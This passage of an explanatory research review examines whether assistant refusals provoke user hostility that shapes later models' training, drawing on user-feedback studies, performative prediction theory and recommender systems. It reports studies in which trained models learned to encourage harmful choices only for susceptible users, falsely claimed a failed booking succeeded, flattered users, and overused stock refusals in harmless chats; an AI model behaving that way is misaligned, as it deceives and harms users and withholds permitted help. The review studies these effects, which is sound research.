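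This route is plausible, but no known study has trained a classifier on a strict assistant's flagged chats and then measured whether the next assistant refused more. The labels could also reverse the effect. If human reviewers marked the 20 provoked users as harmless, the classifier would become more lenient, the improvement Anthropic says it hopes to get from users' data.

More lenient labels are also difficult to apply, because a provoked user and a malicious one may paste in the same text. A classifier that reads one message at a time has to give both the same score. It could distinguish them only by reading the earlier conversation, where the provoked user had asked a harmless question and received a refusal.

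## What have experiments found about learning from hostile or adversarial users?

Training on users' reactions tends to make a model more compliant and agreeable, because users often penalise refusals, even justified ones, and reward agreeable replies. Experiments have found little evidence that users' hostility makes the next model stricter, except when developers overcorrect for bad feedback. These experiments mainly test the last step of the feedback loop, how training changes the next model's behaviour, and most don't distinguish anger from milder displeasure.

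### Refusals and complaints in the logs

Liu and colleagues studied what people praise and complain about in WildChat and LMSYS, two collections of chats with older models. WildChat users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, while the LMSYS chats come from Chatbot Arena. They used GPT-4o-mini to find messages that praised the previous reply or showed that it had fallen short, for example by correcting it or rewording the request. They then counted refusals among the replies that drew praise, the replies that drew complaints, and a random sample.

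Refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and less than 1% in WildChat, and they were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. This counts against a strong version of the loop, in which refusals cause much of the displeasure in the logs. A company that trained on the complaints in these logs would mainly be training on reactions to poor answers, not on reactions to its own earlier refusals.

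The result doesn't rule out a weaker version of the claim. A sample of 1,000 WildChat replies would contain fewer than ten refusals, so refusals could be twice as common before complaints without the difference being detected. The search for feedback was also unreliable. In conversations the researchers had labelled in full, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Errors like these make the groups look more alike than they are. Finally, most of what counts as negative feedback here is calm. Refusals might lead to complaints as often as bad answers do, but to angrier ones, which would fit the higher odds of hostility that Zeng and colleagues found.

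Praise was a problem too. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both collections. The researchers read them and found that users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests. Some LMSYS users who were trying to get round a model's restrictions used praise to encourage it to continue. A model trained to repeat whatever users praised would therefore learn from some replies that should have been refusals.

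### Mixed results from training

Liu and colleagues then trained two small open models, Vicuna and Mistral, in several ways. One method made praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely. In the others, the models learned to imitate new replies written by GPT-4o-mini. In one of these versions, GPT-4o-mini had access to the user's complaint. The table shows the results for WildChat. Higher scores are better, and the two tests use different scales.

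| Training | Vicuna, short questions | Mistral, short questions | Vicuna, long tasks | Mistral, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Encourage praised replies, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Imitate new replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Imitate new replies to requests that had led to a complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
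| Imitate replies written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on short questions but did worse than the other kinds of imitation on long tasks. The researchers suggest this is because the long tasks had clear instructions, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow instructions less closely. Much of the improvement came from imitating a better model, since new replies to random requests also helped. Neither test measured refusals, so we can't tell whether training on praise made the models more willing to answer improper requests.

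Later work has been more successful at learning from complaints. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins had a model revise its replies based on users' follow-up messages. To avoid learning from harmful follow-ups, they discarded any revision that a reward model scored below the original reply. They concluded that filtering for quality was essential.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that needed less filtering. The method learns from the user's next message, and it improved the open model Qwen3-8B on every main test after training on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen for their feedback. With randomly chosen conversations, instruction-following still improved, from 83.9% to 84.5%, but the score for maths and coding fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. This suggests that ordinary logs are more useful than Liu and colleagues'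 results implied. However, the researchers warn that the method can't distinguish benign from adversarial feedback, and their main tests didn't cover refusals either.

### A few hundred complaints about good refusals

The strongest evidence for the permissive outcome comes from ordinary WildChat users. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge from each user's next message how satisfied they were with the previous reply, which produced about 186,000 rated replies for training a reward model. The researchers noticed that some users had complained about correct refusals. They had the language model check the data again, found about 572 of these complaints (0.3% of the data), and corrected the ratings.

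To measure the correction's effect, they trained the reward model again without it and tested both versions on pairs of replies, where guessing would be right half the time. When refusing was the right choice, the corrected model scored the refusal higher in 90.4% of pairs, compared with 28.5% for the uncorrected model.

These few ratings probably had such a large effect because the data contained little else about refusals. If refusals made up 1% of the rated replies, the upper limit that Liu and colleagues found for WildChat, there would be about 1,900 of them, and the 572 would be nearly a third. Refusals can therefore be too rare to explain most complaints but common enough for those complaints to determine how a reward model scores refusals.

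The correction also reduced the reward model's accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should score higher, from 97.0% to 72.0%. A few hundred ratings had changed the model from undervaluing good refusals to often undervaluing good answers. A developer who fixed the first problem without checking for the second could make the next assistant stricter than intended.

The experiment is limited because a language model decided which refusals were justified, and Peng and colleagues didn't measure how angry the complaints were. The assistant they trained with the corrected reward model got better at maths, writing and following instructions, but they reported no matching assistant trained with the uncorrected one. We therefore know that the complaints changed a reward model, but not how much they would change an assistant's refusals.

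### Helpers and trolls

Earlier research on bad feedback mostly studied people who give it on purpose. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages using labels from simulated users. The training set had only 200 messages, about ten from each user. When every user was a helper who labelled messages correctly, the classifier misclassified 4% of test messages. The researchers then replaced half the helpers with trolls of various kinds.

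| Type of troll | What they do | Errors with no filter | Errors after removing suspect messages | Errors after removing suspect users and messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reverse 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| Master | Do the same with messages chosen to be hard to judge | 29% | 18% | 11% |
| Safe | Label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| Unsafe | Label everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% |
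| Lazy | Often label at random | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Gaslight | Send only hard-to-judge unsafe messages and label them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% |

The filter in the last column uses each user's record, because one odd label might be a mistake but several from the same person suggest a troll. It trains a classifier on part of the data, predicts the labels for the rest, and repeats this until every message has a prediction. It then discards everything from users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often, and only the disputed labels from everyone else.

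Gaslight trolls defeated this filter because nobody else had supplied correct labels for the kind of message they sent. The filter was trained on the same data it was meant to clean, so it could not detect that the trolls' labels were wrong. Removing suspect data even made the errors more frequent.

Complaints about justified refusals could get through for the same reason. If most people dislike being refused, a filter trained on their ratings will learn to expect low ratings for refusals, and it will find nothing suspicious in them. It might even discard the unusual user who approved of a good refusal. Unlike a troll, someone who presses thumbs-down after a justified refusal is usually giving an honest reaction, so a filter that looks for dishonest users is the wrong tool. (Deliberate poisoning, in which attackers plant feedback to control what a model learns, needs no provocation from refusals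 and is a separate security problem.)

### What happened with BlenderBot 3

Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on 527 messages to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot for open-ended conversation that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. Once again, considering each person's other messages helped to identify bad ones. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) later ran a much larger test in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, using the chatbot's conversations to train its successor, BlenderBot 3x.

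A conversation counted as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this rough measure, about 30% of participants had adversarial conversations. Paid reviewers judged 23.0% of the human messages in those conversations inappropriate, compared with 4.8% in the others. Both rates are far above the rate of insults in the 2023 logs, but "inappropriate" covers more than insults, and people who chat with a bot for fun may behave worse than people who need its help.

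Rude users' ratings were still informative, however. The table shows how often reviewers thought a reply was good, depending on the user's reaction.

| User's reaction to the reply | Reviewers approved, standard conversations | Reviewers approved, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No rating | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Called it inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Called it off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

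If adversarial users had rated at random, reviewers would have approved of the replies those users liked about as often as the ones they disliked. A company that threw away all feedback from hostile conversations would lose many fair complaints.

This may be why filtering out suspect users helped much less than it had in the simulation. Filtering raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on users' ratings from 80.7% to 82.0%, while one trained on the reviewers' judgements reached 88.8%. The more recent results from Peng and colleagues suggest that an average like this can be misleading. Their correction barely changed accuracy on ordinary chat (79.3%, compared with 80.0% without it), but it greatly changed how the reward model judged refusals.

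Xu and colleagues also tested what happens when a chatbot imitates its users, which masking is meant to prevent. Adding the human side of the conversations to the training data reduced the share of replies that the reward model classified as good from 82.9% to 79.0%.

The clearest example of the restrictive outcome came from an attempt to make the chatbot safer. Where it had said something unsafe, the researchers trained it to give a stock reply instead, saying that the subject seemed sensitive and asking to talk about something else. On the most adversarial conversations, the share of safe replies rose from 59.8% to 99.4%. But the share of replies that the reward model rated as good fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. The researchers explain that when a stock reply appears so often in training, a model can overuse it, even in harmless conversations.

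The developers solved this by varying the reply, making it mention the topic, and training the model not to use it in safe conversations. The share of good replies returned to 90.4%, and 99.6% of replies to the most adversarial conversations were safe. The excessive caution therefore came from how the developers used hostile conversations, and they could correct it without losing the safety improvement.

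People judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor, and the new model was also safer in difficult conversations. So a company can release a chatbot, collect many hostile conversations, and train a better successor on them. But the developers also relied on paid reviewers and existing safety data, as Nie and colleagues later relied on annotators for Meta's character chatbot. They didn't test whether users were less hostile to the successor, so the study can't show whether the feedback loop continues.

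### When a reply counts as success

A company may prefer signals that need no reviewers, such as whether the user wrote back. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used BlenderBot 3's conversations to train a separate classifier for each of several signals. For each message, a smaller BlenderBot model wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier chose the one most likely to produce the desired reaction. The "preference" column below shows how often reviewers preferred these replies minus how often they preferred the original model's.

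| Reaction the classifier aimed for | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 17.0% | 9.0% | – |
| The user replies | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1 point |
| The user writes at least 20 words | 17.0% | 12.5% | +12 points |
| The user writes at least five words with positive sentiment | 9.5% | 6.0% | +6.5 points |
| The user writes at least five joyful words | 8.5% | 6.0% | +9.5 points |

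The researchers suggest that the first signal favoured controversial and unfriendly replies because such replies provoke people into answering. The signal based on long messages has a similar flaw, since a 20-word message may be a complaint. But reviewers liked the replies from this signal best overall, so a test of general preference would not have shown that more of them were unfriendly.

These percentages seem to come from about 200 replies for each signal. With samples that small, the rise in controversial replies from 17.0% to 24.5% could plausibly be chance, though the fall to 8.5% is harder to explain by chance. Pang and colleagues selected among replies and didn't retrain the model, so the experiment shows which replies each signal favours but not how much training on that signal would change the model.

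Meta's later work with live users supports the finding about positive signals. The more cheerful models that Han and colleagues trained gained the most hearts in roleplay, relationship support and casual chat. So a positive signal avoids rewarding arguments, but it can encourage an assistant to flatter people and tell them what they want to hear. The finding about replies has had no comparable test in live training, although Nie and colleagues gave up rewarding continued chats directly.

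### Learning which users to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model could learn to behave badly only with users who would reward it for doing so. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. They then trained it on the ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

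In one setting, simulated users told the assistant they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs again. Most preferred sound advice, but 2% were susceptible and gave high ratings when the assistant encouraged them. The background text for these users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the assistant. After training, the assistant encouraged the susceptible users and continued to give the others appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the background text didn't say the users were gullible, so it could identify them from less obvious clues.

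In another setting, closer to an ordinary refusal, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a low rating when it admitted the failure, which is like refusing because of inability, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. People's preference for a made-up answer over an admission of inability could therefore make a model less honest.

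The researchers tried to prevent this by having GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. It worked in part, but there were two problems:

- **Borderline cases.** In the setting about harmful wishes, the assistant still became more harmful by learning from conversations that the filter considered just acceptable.
- **Subtler behaviour.** In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about the booking but began to talk users out of making one, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had trouble recognising this as harmful.

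Adding ordinary safety data didn't solve the problem either, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training mix. It improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language but did little to stop the model from encouraging harmful wishes. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on those tests, which contained few of the cues that triggered the bad behaviour.

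Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn this kind of selective behaviour, but it doesn't show how often commercial training produces it. The flattery of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, which OpenAI's evaluations also missed, partly confirms the finding with real users. No known study has shown that training on real users' ratings teaches a model to single out a small group.

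The same thing could happen with hostile users, though this is an extrapolation because the experiment included none. Insults are easier to detect than gullibility. If people who insult an assistant give it good ratings only when it gives in, training could teach it to give in to them and stay firm with everyone else. Safety tests that use only polite requests would miss the change.

### Which outcome the experiments favour

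The evidence on refusals favours the permissive outcome. Users voted against refusals on Chatbot Arena and praised improper compliance in the logs, and Han and colleagues found that safety and hearts were negatively correlated. The strongest evidence is the reward model that learned to prefer the wrong reply when refusing was right. On tone and honesty, the experiments favour the appeasing outcome. A model could become both more permissive and more appeasing.

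The restrictive outcome appeared only after developers intervened, through BlenderBot's stock reply and the corrected ratings in WildReward. A company that trains on user feedback may therefore face opposite pressures on refusals from its users and its own safety measures. This may explain why false refusals barely changed in the experiment with Meta's heart reward.

It is much less clear that refusals create the pressure toward permissiveness by making users hostile, since people who want something harmful may complain about even a tactful refusal. To isolate the effect of provoked hostility, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on logs from a strict assistant and a more permissive one, with the same mix of users and requests in both sets, and compare how often the resulting models refuse.

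## When would the loop grow, and when would it die out?

Whether the loop grows or dies out depends on its gain, which is the size of a change in refusals after one full turn of the loop divided by its size at the start. Suppose one model refuses 10 percentage points more often than usual, and users' reactions lead its successor to refuse 5 points more often than usual. The gain is then 0.5, and the increase fades over the next few models. If the gain were above 1, the increase would grow. Judging by the 2023 logs, the gain is probably far below 1, but that estimate leaves out habits that users and companies carry over from one model to the next.

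### Models that change their own data

Most machine learning theory assumes that the data stay the same whatever the model does. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) replaces that assumption with a distribution map, D(θ), where θ is all the adjustable numbers in a model and D(θ) is the data people produce once that model is in use. For an assistant, θ determines which requests it refuses, among much else, and D(θ) is the logs it collects, including any insults.

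The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z from D(θ)

where ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on one example. Because θ appears twice, there are two ways to lower the risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call them learning, which means fitting the current data better, and steering, which means changing the data into something easier to fit. An assistant that drove away everyone who complains would get fewer complaints through steering.

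A model is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is stable if it is the best model for the data it produced, so retraining on those data gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads when the forecast is 50%, and each additional point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to that chance. The stable forecast is 62.5%, because it matches the chance of heads it produces. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 66.7%, even though the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. The higher forecast slightly overstates the chance of heads, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

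A stable model can still be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts them. If an assistant's refusals led everyone to stop asking about cleaning products, its logs would contain no complaints about those refusals, and retraining on the logs would give no reason to change the policy.

### When retraining settles

Suppose a company repeatedly collects data from its current model and replaces it with whichever model has the lowest loss on those data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process settles on a single stable model if

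ε < γ / β

The three quantities are:

- Sensitivity, ε, is how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount.
- Strong convexity, γ, is how firmly the data pin down the best model. It requires the loss to be shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. In a shallow bowl, a slight change in the data can move that point a long way.
- Smoothness, β, is how much a small change in an example can alter its pull on the model. Despite the name, a larger β means a less smooth loss.

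Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain. If ε is 0.1, β is 4 and γ is 1, the limit is 0.4, and at most 6.4% of the original distance remains after three rounds.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to settle if any of the conditions is not met. In one of their examples, the model is a single number between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 0 when the model's number is at least 1/2, and 1 when it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Users could react similarly if they tolerated refusals up to a certain rate, then switched to override text all at once.

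Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved a result that covers such sudden reactions. If a learning method's average loss over many rounds comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight, then a random mixture of all the models it has produced is approximately stable, however people react. In the 1, 0, 1, 0 example, a developer who trained on all past rounds instead of only the latest would get models closer and closer to 1/2. Keeping old data can therefore steady a loop that would otherwise keep swinging. However, the guarantee applies only to the mixture, so the refusal rate may still keep changing from one model to the next.

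### Why the theorem doesn't carry over to assistants

Large language models don't satisfy strong convexity, the bowl condition, because many settings of their parameters can fit the data almost equally well. Perdomo and colleagues showed that without it, even a very weak reaction from users can keep retraining from settling. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining an assistant will settle, but that doesn't mean the assistant's refusals will swing or spiral.

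The theorem also measures change in a model's parameters, which users never see. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that people usually react to what a model does, so two models that behave the same should provoke the same reaction even if their parameters differ. The researchers also knew of no real-world dataset that records how people's data changed across a series of deployed models, so there is no measured value of ε to put into the theorem. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats estimating this sensitivity as a key step in working out how certain we can be about a model trained in a loop, since errors in one round carry over into the next.

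Companies also train on much more than the latest logs. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, studied the case in which only part of the data reacts to the model. The limit on the loop gain then shrinks in proportion, so if reactive logs made up 5% of the data, the limit would be a twentieth as large. For refusals, though, the relevant share may be how much of the evidence about refusals comes from users' reactions, which could be far more than 5%. The complaints about correct refusals in WildReward suggest this, since they were few but influential.

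Lee and Zrnic also allow for changes that the model didn't cause, such as the arrival of new kinds of users. These changes keep moving the stable model, so a company could see its refusal rate change from year to year even if the feedback loop had no effect.

Finally, the original theory assumes that people react only to the current model and finish reacting before the next round of training. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the reaction also depend on the previous state of the population, and allows some groups to adapt faster than others. This seems closer to how people use assistants. Someone who has learned to open with false credentials may keep doing so after a more permissive model arrives, while other users may take months to learn this.

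### A two-line model

A much simpler model avoids the problem with parameters by tracking only the refusal rate, r, and the share of users' messages that are hostile, h:

h = h₀ + a r

r′ = r₀ + b h

In the first line, h₀ is the hostility that would exist without any refusals, and a is how much refusals add. In the second, r′ is the next model's refusal rate, r₀ is what that rate would be if hostility had no influence on training, and b is how strongly hostility changes it. Putting the first line into the second gives

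r′ = r₀ + b h₀ + ab r

so the loop gain is ab. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses retraining with an equation of the same form and shows that it settles only if the gain is between −1 and 1. The refusal rate then settles at (r₀ + b h₀) / (1 − ab). The table shows what happens to a model that starts 8 percentage points above that rate.

| Loop gain | First model | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
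|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +8 | +12 | +18 | +27 | +40.5 |
| 0.5 | +8 | +4 | +2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | +8 | −4 | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| −1.5 | +8 | −12 | +18 | −27 | +40.5 |

If refusals increase hostility, the gain has the same sign as b. In the restrictive outcome, b is positive, so hostility makes the next model stricter and the loop reinforces itself. In the permissive outcome, b is negative, and the loop counteracts the original change but can overshoot. If the next model refuses too little, complaints fall and the model after that becomes stricter again. If the company trains on logs that are two models old, each swing lasts two models and the swings take twice as long to fade.

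The loop can't grow forever, because an assistant's refusal rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. A company would probably step in long before it reached either limit.

Hardt points out that if nothing else changes, three successive models are enough to calculate the gain. For example, if the refusal rates are 20%, 15% and 12.5%, they fall by 5 points and then by 2.5, so the gain is 0.5. This wouldn't work for the fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbot, because Meta also changed the training between versions.

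### An estimate from the 2023 logs

The loop grows only if b is larger than 1/a, where a is the chance of a hostile message after a refusal minus the chance after an ordinary reply. We can estimate a from the odds ratios that Zeng and colleagues found for refusals, if we treat those ratios as the effect of refusing.

| Assumption | Hostile after an ordinary reply | Hostile after a refusal | a | b needed for growth |
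|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio with the usual controls (1.97) | 1.66% | 3.22% | 0.016 | 64 |
| Odds ratio without controls (2.17) | 1.66% | 3.53% | 0.019 | 53 |
| Odds ratio after also controlling for earlier hostility (1.72) | 1.66% | 2.82% | 0.012 | 86 |
| Only profanity, insults and threats, with the ratio still at 1.97 | 0.13% | 0.26% | 0.0013 | about 800 |

In the first row, runaway growth would require each extra percentage point of hostility to raise the next model's refusals by 64 percentage points. That seems implausible, and the requirements in the other rows are not much more plausible. A few of the replies used to calculate the 1.66% baseline were refusals, but correcting for this would change little.

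No known study has measured b. Experiments on training with user feedback suggest it is negative, since users' displeasure tended to make models more compliant. For illustration, suppose b is −5, so that each point of hostility lowers the next model's refusal rate by 5 points, and the company would otherwise choose a refusal rate of 15%. The gain is then about −0.08. If one model's refusal rate were 10 points above the settled rate, the next model's would be about 0.8 points below it, and the following model's would be almost exactly at the settled rate.

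In this example, hostility still has a large effect on refusals. The baseline hostility of 1.66%, which would exist even if the assistant never refused, lowers the refusal rate from 15% to 6.7%. The extra hostility that refusals provoke lowers it only to 6.2%. Training on hostile users' reactions could therefore make an assistant much more permissive, even if refusals had provoked hardly any of the hostility.

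### How memory makes growth easier

The two-line model assumes that the company starts each new model from the same r₀ and that users begin afresh with each one. Suppose instead that a share m of any change in refusals carries over to the next model without any help from users, perhaps because it imitates the old model's replies. Suppose also that a share s of any change in hostility carries over as habit. The two lines become

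h = h₀ + s × (previous h) + a r

r′ = r₀ + m r + b h

With a positive b, the loop now grows if

ab > (1 − m)(1 − s)

With no memory, the right-hand side is 1, as before. Memory makes it smaller, so a much weaker reaction is enough for the loop to grow. The table uses the value of a from the first row of the previous table.

| What carries over from one model to the next | b needed for growth |
|---|---|
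| Nothing | 64 |
| 80% of a change in users' hostility | 13 |
| 90% of a change in refusals | 6.4 |
| Both | 1.3 |

If b were 5 and there were no memory, a change in refusals would shrink to 8% of its size after one model. With both kinds of memory, it would eventually grow by about 15% per model. The estimate from the logs is therefore much stronger evidence against a fast spiral than against a slow one.

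These values of m and s are invented, and no known study has measured either for an assistant. Hardt offers some guidance on m. If a language model learns from a mixture of its predecessor's text and a fixed source of good data, each round multiplies its distance from the good source by the share of text that came from the predecessor. An m of 0.9 would fit a company that took 90% of its examples about refusals from the old model's own replies. Keeping all the data from earlier rounds makes recovery slower still. If half of each round's new data came from the good source, the remaining distance would fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it would take about four times as many rounds. Meta's character chatbot probably had a lower m, because its new versions learned from fresh replies instead of the old versions' own.

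Memory has a different effect if b is negative. If 90% of a change in refusals carries over and b is −5, each model keeps about 82% of its predecessor's deviation. The refusal rate then drifts back without swinging, slightly faster than it would if users had no influence. It swings back and forth only if the reaction is strong enough to outweigh what the new model inherits.

Users may also come to like what a model gives them. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) modelled users whose tastes drift toward a model's output while the model learns from the outputs they choose. If the company trains the model only on those outputs, one with a large enough early advantage eventually crowds out all the others. If the training data also includes enough fixed reference data, the system settles on the same outcome wherever it starts.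 Wei and colleagues supported this with experiments on image generators and the small language model GPT-2.

This could make the appeasing outcome reinforce itself if people got used to apologetic replies and then chose them more often. It fits anger at refusals less well, because the users in the model never come to dislike what they are given.

### Topics, copied prompts and departing users

A loop can grow on one topic while the average refusal rate barely changes. In Hardt's equations, the strength of the feedback can vary between kinds of input, and each kind then changes separately. Suppose people asking about a particular medicine send a hostile message after 10% of ordinary replies and 40% of refusals. Then a is 0.3, and b only has to exceed about 3.3 for refusals on that topic to grow. If the topic accounted for 1% of replies, a rise in its refusal rate from 10% to 60% would add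 only half a percentage point to the overall rate. In a real model, training on one topic also affects others, which could spread the problem or dampen it.

The estimate of a also counts only the next message in the same conversation. Some of the hostility it misses comes later in that conversation, since hostile users tend to stay hostile. The odds ratio that Zeng and colleagues found for this implies that about 31% of hostile messages would be followed immediately by another. Even if refusals caused the whole chain, a would rise by only about 40%, and b would still have to exceed 45 for the loop to grow.

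Copied prompts are harder to account for. Zeng and colleagues found that 37.4% of flagged messages were exact repeats of earlier ones. Someone who gets round a refusal can post the text online, and thousands of people can then paste it in to start their own conversations. The original refusal would have helped cause all those messages, but none of them would count towards *a*.

When users leave, the share of hostile messages in the logs can change even if the remaining users behave as before. Suppose there are 900 patient users, whose messages are hostile 1% of the time, and 100 impatient ones, whose messages are hostile 20% of the time. If they all write equally often, 2.9% of messages are hostile. If refusals drive away 300 of the patient users, the share rises to 3.7%. If they drive away 50 of the impatient users instead, it falls to 2.0%, and a stricter assistant appears to have calmer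 users. Fybish and Susnjak describe this kind of process as a sampling feedback loop, in which a group can shrink from one round of training to the next until it vanishes from the data.

A company that relies on its current users' conversations may misjudge everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses models that affect both their existing users and the wider population. In the worst case, existing users behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. Similarly, if people who don't accept an assistant's refusals go elsewhere, a company reading the logs could wrongly conclude that people accept them.

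These estimates all treat the association between refusals and hostility as causal, which is risky. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) showed that if a model's output is fully determined by what it knows about a person, the data it collects generally can't separate the effect of the output from the effect of the person's circumstances. Likewise, if an assistant always refused one kind of request and always answered another, we could not tell from its logs whether users were reacting to the refusal or would have been hostile anyway.

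An assistant's output varies randomly, so the same request may get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Comparing those cases could solve this problem, but Zeng and colleagues didn't do that. If differences between requests explain the whole association, then a is zero and there is no loop, however strongly hostility affects training.

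## What do recommender systems show about loops of this kind?

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, songs or products to show people, can change what users do and then learn from the change. In a large field experiment, a one-week campaign altered people's behaviour and their feeds for weeks afterwards. But most of the other evidence on these loops comes from simulations, and assistants differ from recommenders in ways that matter for refusals.

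Recommender systems are the best-studied comparison because they repeat the loop quickly and record each step. A video app shows a clip, records whether the user watches or skips it, and uses that record to choose later clips. It learns little about how the user would react to clips it never shows. Similarly, an assistant that refuses a request gets no evidence of how the user would have reacted to an answer.

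### A reminder to go to sleep

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed.

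The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with a control group of 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. The campaign aimed to reduce late-night use, but the first group's late-night use was 14.75% higher that week and still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. In the weeks after the campaign, games' share of the first group's recommendations was about 4% larger than in the control group, and books' share was about 2% smaller.

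Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed those users any, so it got little feedback that could correct the mistake until the campaign forced it to show more. Users' responses then influenced its later recommendations.

Because the platform assigned users at random, we can be fairly confident that the campaign caused the lasting changes. The recommender's role is an inference, because people who stayed up watching videos for a week may have formed a habit, and there was no comparison group whose recommender ignored that week's data. The changes in the feeds also only partly fit the recommender explanation. Categories that tended to appear alongside celebrity videos generally gained the most, but celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than games. The recommender takes the time of day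 into account, so some of the shift may reflect more viewing at night.

If the explanation is right, something similar could happen with an assistant that refuses almost every question on a topic. Its logs would contain few reactions to good answers, so retraining might not change the refusal policy. A short trial in which the assistant answered those questions could then affect models trained long after the trial ended.

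### Simulated users who grew more alike

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items arrived and each user chose one item based on their own tastes and the recommender's ranking. It compared six recommenders, including one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that had exact information about what each user would enjoy.

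The researchers measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two people have each watched ten films and five are the same, the result is 5/15, or one third. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the researchers used the overlap under the ideal recommender as their baseline.

When Chaney and colleagues trained the recommenders only once, users became slightly more alike for a while and then returned to the baseline. When they retrained at every step, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the baseline. This extra similarity grew with each round, without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed what they chose. The users who lost the most enjoyment relative to the ideal tended to be those who had become most like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues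 suggest that people with unusual tastes may be harmed more, because the recommender represents them poorly.

The users' tastes did not change in this simulation, but they were choosing from what the company showed them. A company that saw only the logs could have wrongly concluded that its users wanted increasingly similar things.

Later work casts doubt on whether feedback caused the similarity. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, rebuilt the simulated environment and added for comparison a recommender that learned from randomly chosen items, so that its own choices could not bias its data. This recommender made users' recommendations more alike than the ordinary one did, so feedback seems to have reduced similarity in that environment. In a second environment, based on real film ratings, feedback increased it. Krauth,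 Wang and Jordan suggest that the type of model and the amount of data can matter more than the loop. Their study wasn't an exact replication, because it measured the overlap in what the system recommended, not in what users chose.

The effect also depends on what researchers measure. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated repeated retraining on Amazon purchase data in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. Each person's purchases became more varied, but demand across all users concentrated on a few popular items. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that real-world findings on diversity often conflict too. Online experiments tend to be short and limited by what platforms allow, while simulation results depend on the simulation's assumptions.

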